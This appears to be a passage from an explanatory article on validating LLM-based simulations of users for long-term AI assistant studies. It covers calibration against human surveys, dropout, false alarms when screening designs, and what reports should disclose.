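To correct a simulated six-month result, the team needs data from people who have used the assistant for six months. Calibrating the simulation this way can therefore reduce the number of people a long study needs, but not its length. The team could start the human study and the simulation on the same day, correct the simulated results as each survey comes in, and label simulated results beyond the latest survey as forecasts.

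Dropout can distort the correction too. If the people whose beliefs changed most stop answering, the measured shift will be too small, and the correction will carry that error into the simulated estimate. Zhang and colleagues reached only 37 percent of their original sample after a year.

A team could also measure the simulator's six-month error on an older assistant and assume the error will be the same for the new one. That would save time, but it is heuristic validation again. A firmer approach, which Hullman describes for other experiments, is to define all the relevant settings first and test a random sample of them with people. For example, a developer with 40 designs could choose eight at random for a six-month human study. The errors for those eight would give a fair estimate of the simulator's accuracy across all 40, but not of its accuracy for a model released the following year.

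### Exploring and confirming

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for wider use of simulations. They say researchers can already use them cautiously for pilot studies and exploration, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. They want researchers to keep improving simulators and checking them against human data as models become more capable.

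Part of the evidence for simulated users is a study that interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a language model to create a simulated twin of that person. The twins predicted people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. That is impressive for predicting stable opinions, but it doesn't show that the twins could predict which opinions would change, since a twin can score well by reproducing what someone usually thinks.

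Anthis and colleagues list five obstacles to simulating people: too little variety, errors about particular groups, excessive agreeableness, human-like answers produced by non-human reasoning, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. They consider all five solvable, for example through detailed interviews and training on social science data. The last obstacle is the most serious for long-term studies, because no one has yet observed how a new assistant affects people after six months.

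Hullman also accepts exploratory use but doubts that it will always save effort. In one large set of replications, language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects found in people. They also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Each figure is the highest among several models, and the two may come from different models. If one model produced both, a significant simulated result would provide almost no evidence about whether an effect was real.

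Suppose a developer has 100 possible designs, of which 10 would make users lonelier. A simulator flags 8 of the harmful designs and 27 of the 90 harmless ones. The developer can then test 35 designs with people instead of 100, and 8 of the 35 (23 percent) will be harmful, compared with 10 percent of the original 100. If the simulator instead flagged 75 of the harmless designs, fewer than 10 percent of the flagged designs would be harmful, which is no better than choosing designs at random.

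Even the better simulator misses two harmful designs. If the developer releases every unflagged design, it is relying on the simulation to confirm that those designs are safe. Anthis and colleagues' tolerance of false alarms makes sense when people will check every warning, but it doesn't justify treating the absence of a warning as proof of safety. Testing a random sample of the unflagged designs would show how often the simulator misses harmful ones.

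The two views differ more over what better simulators would allow. Anthis and colleagues hope that improved accuracy will soon support much wider use. Hullman thinks a more accurate simulator would make calibration more precise, but researchers would still need human participants to confirm an effect.

### What a report should disclose

| Information | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The model that played the users, its prompts, personas and memory | Another model or persona could reverse the result |
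| The exact version of the assistant | The result may not apply to its successor |
| The number of rounds and what happened between sessions | Sixty simulated days may include no sleep, forgetting or other people |
| The strongest test the simulator passed, with the measure, population and duration | Success with shoppers in one conversation says little about loneliness after months |
| The simulated, human and corrected estimates, with margins of error | Readers can see how much the simulation changed the answer |
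| The correlation between people's changes and their twins' | It shows how much the simulated users could add |
| How the team recruited people and how many dropped out | The correction assumes that they represent the target population |
| Answers to negative control questions with each assistant | They can reveal that the assistants talked to different kinds of user |
| Every design and prompt the team tried | A team can always pick the one that gave the most striking result |
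| Whether the human results were public before the model's training ended | The model may have remembered them |

The summary should report corrected results separately from forecasts. In the invented study, the team could report a corrected shift of 0.25 points after four weeks, based on 100 people and 2,000 simulated users. The margin of error is about 0.20 points either way if individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point and the twins' shifts have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the people they simulate. The team could also report the simulated shift of 1.50 points at month six, but only if it states that nobody has compared the simulation with people after week four.

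When teams use simulations to choose which experiments to run, Hullman also wants them to publish what the simulation predicted alongside what people eventually did. A developer that did this for every design it tested would gradually learn how often its simulator raises false alarms.
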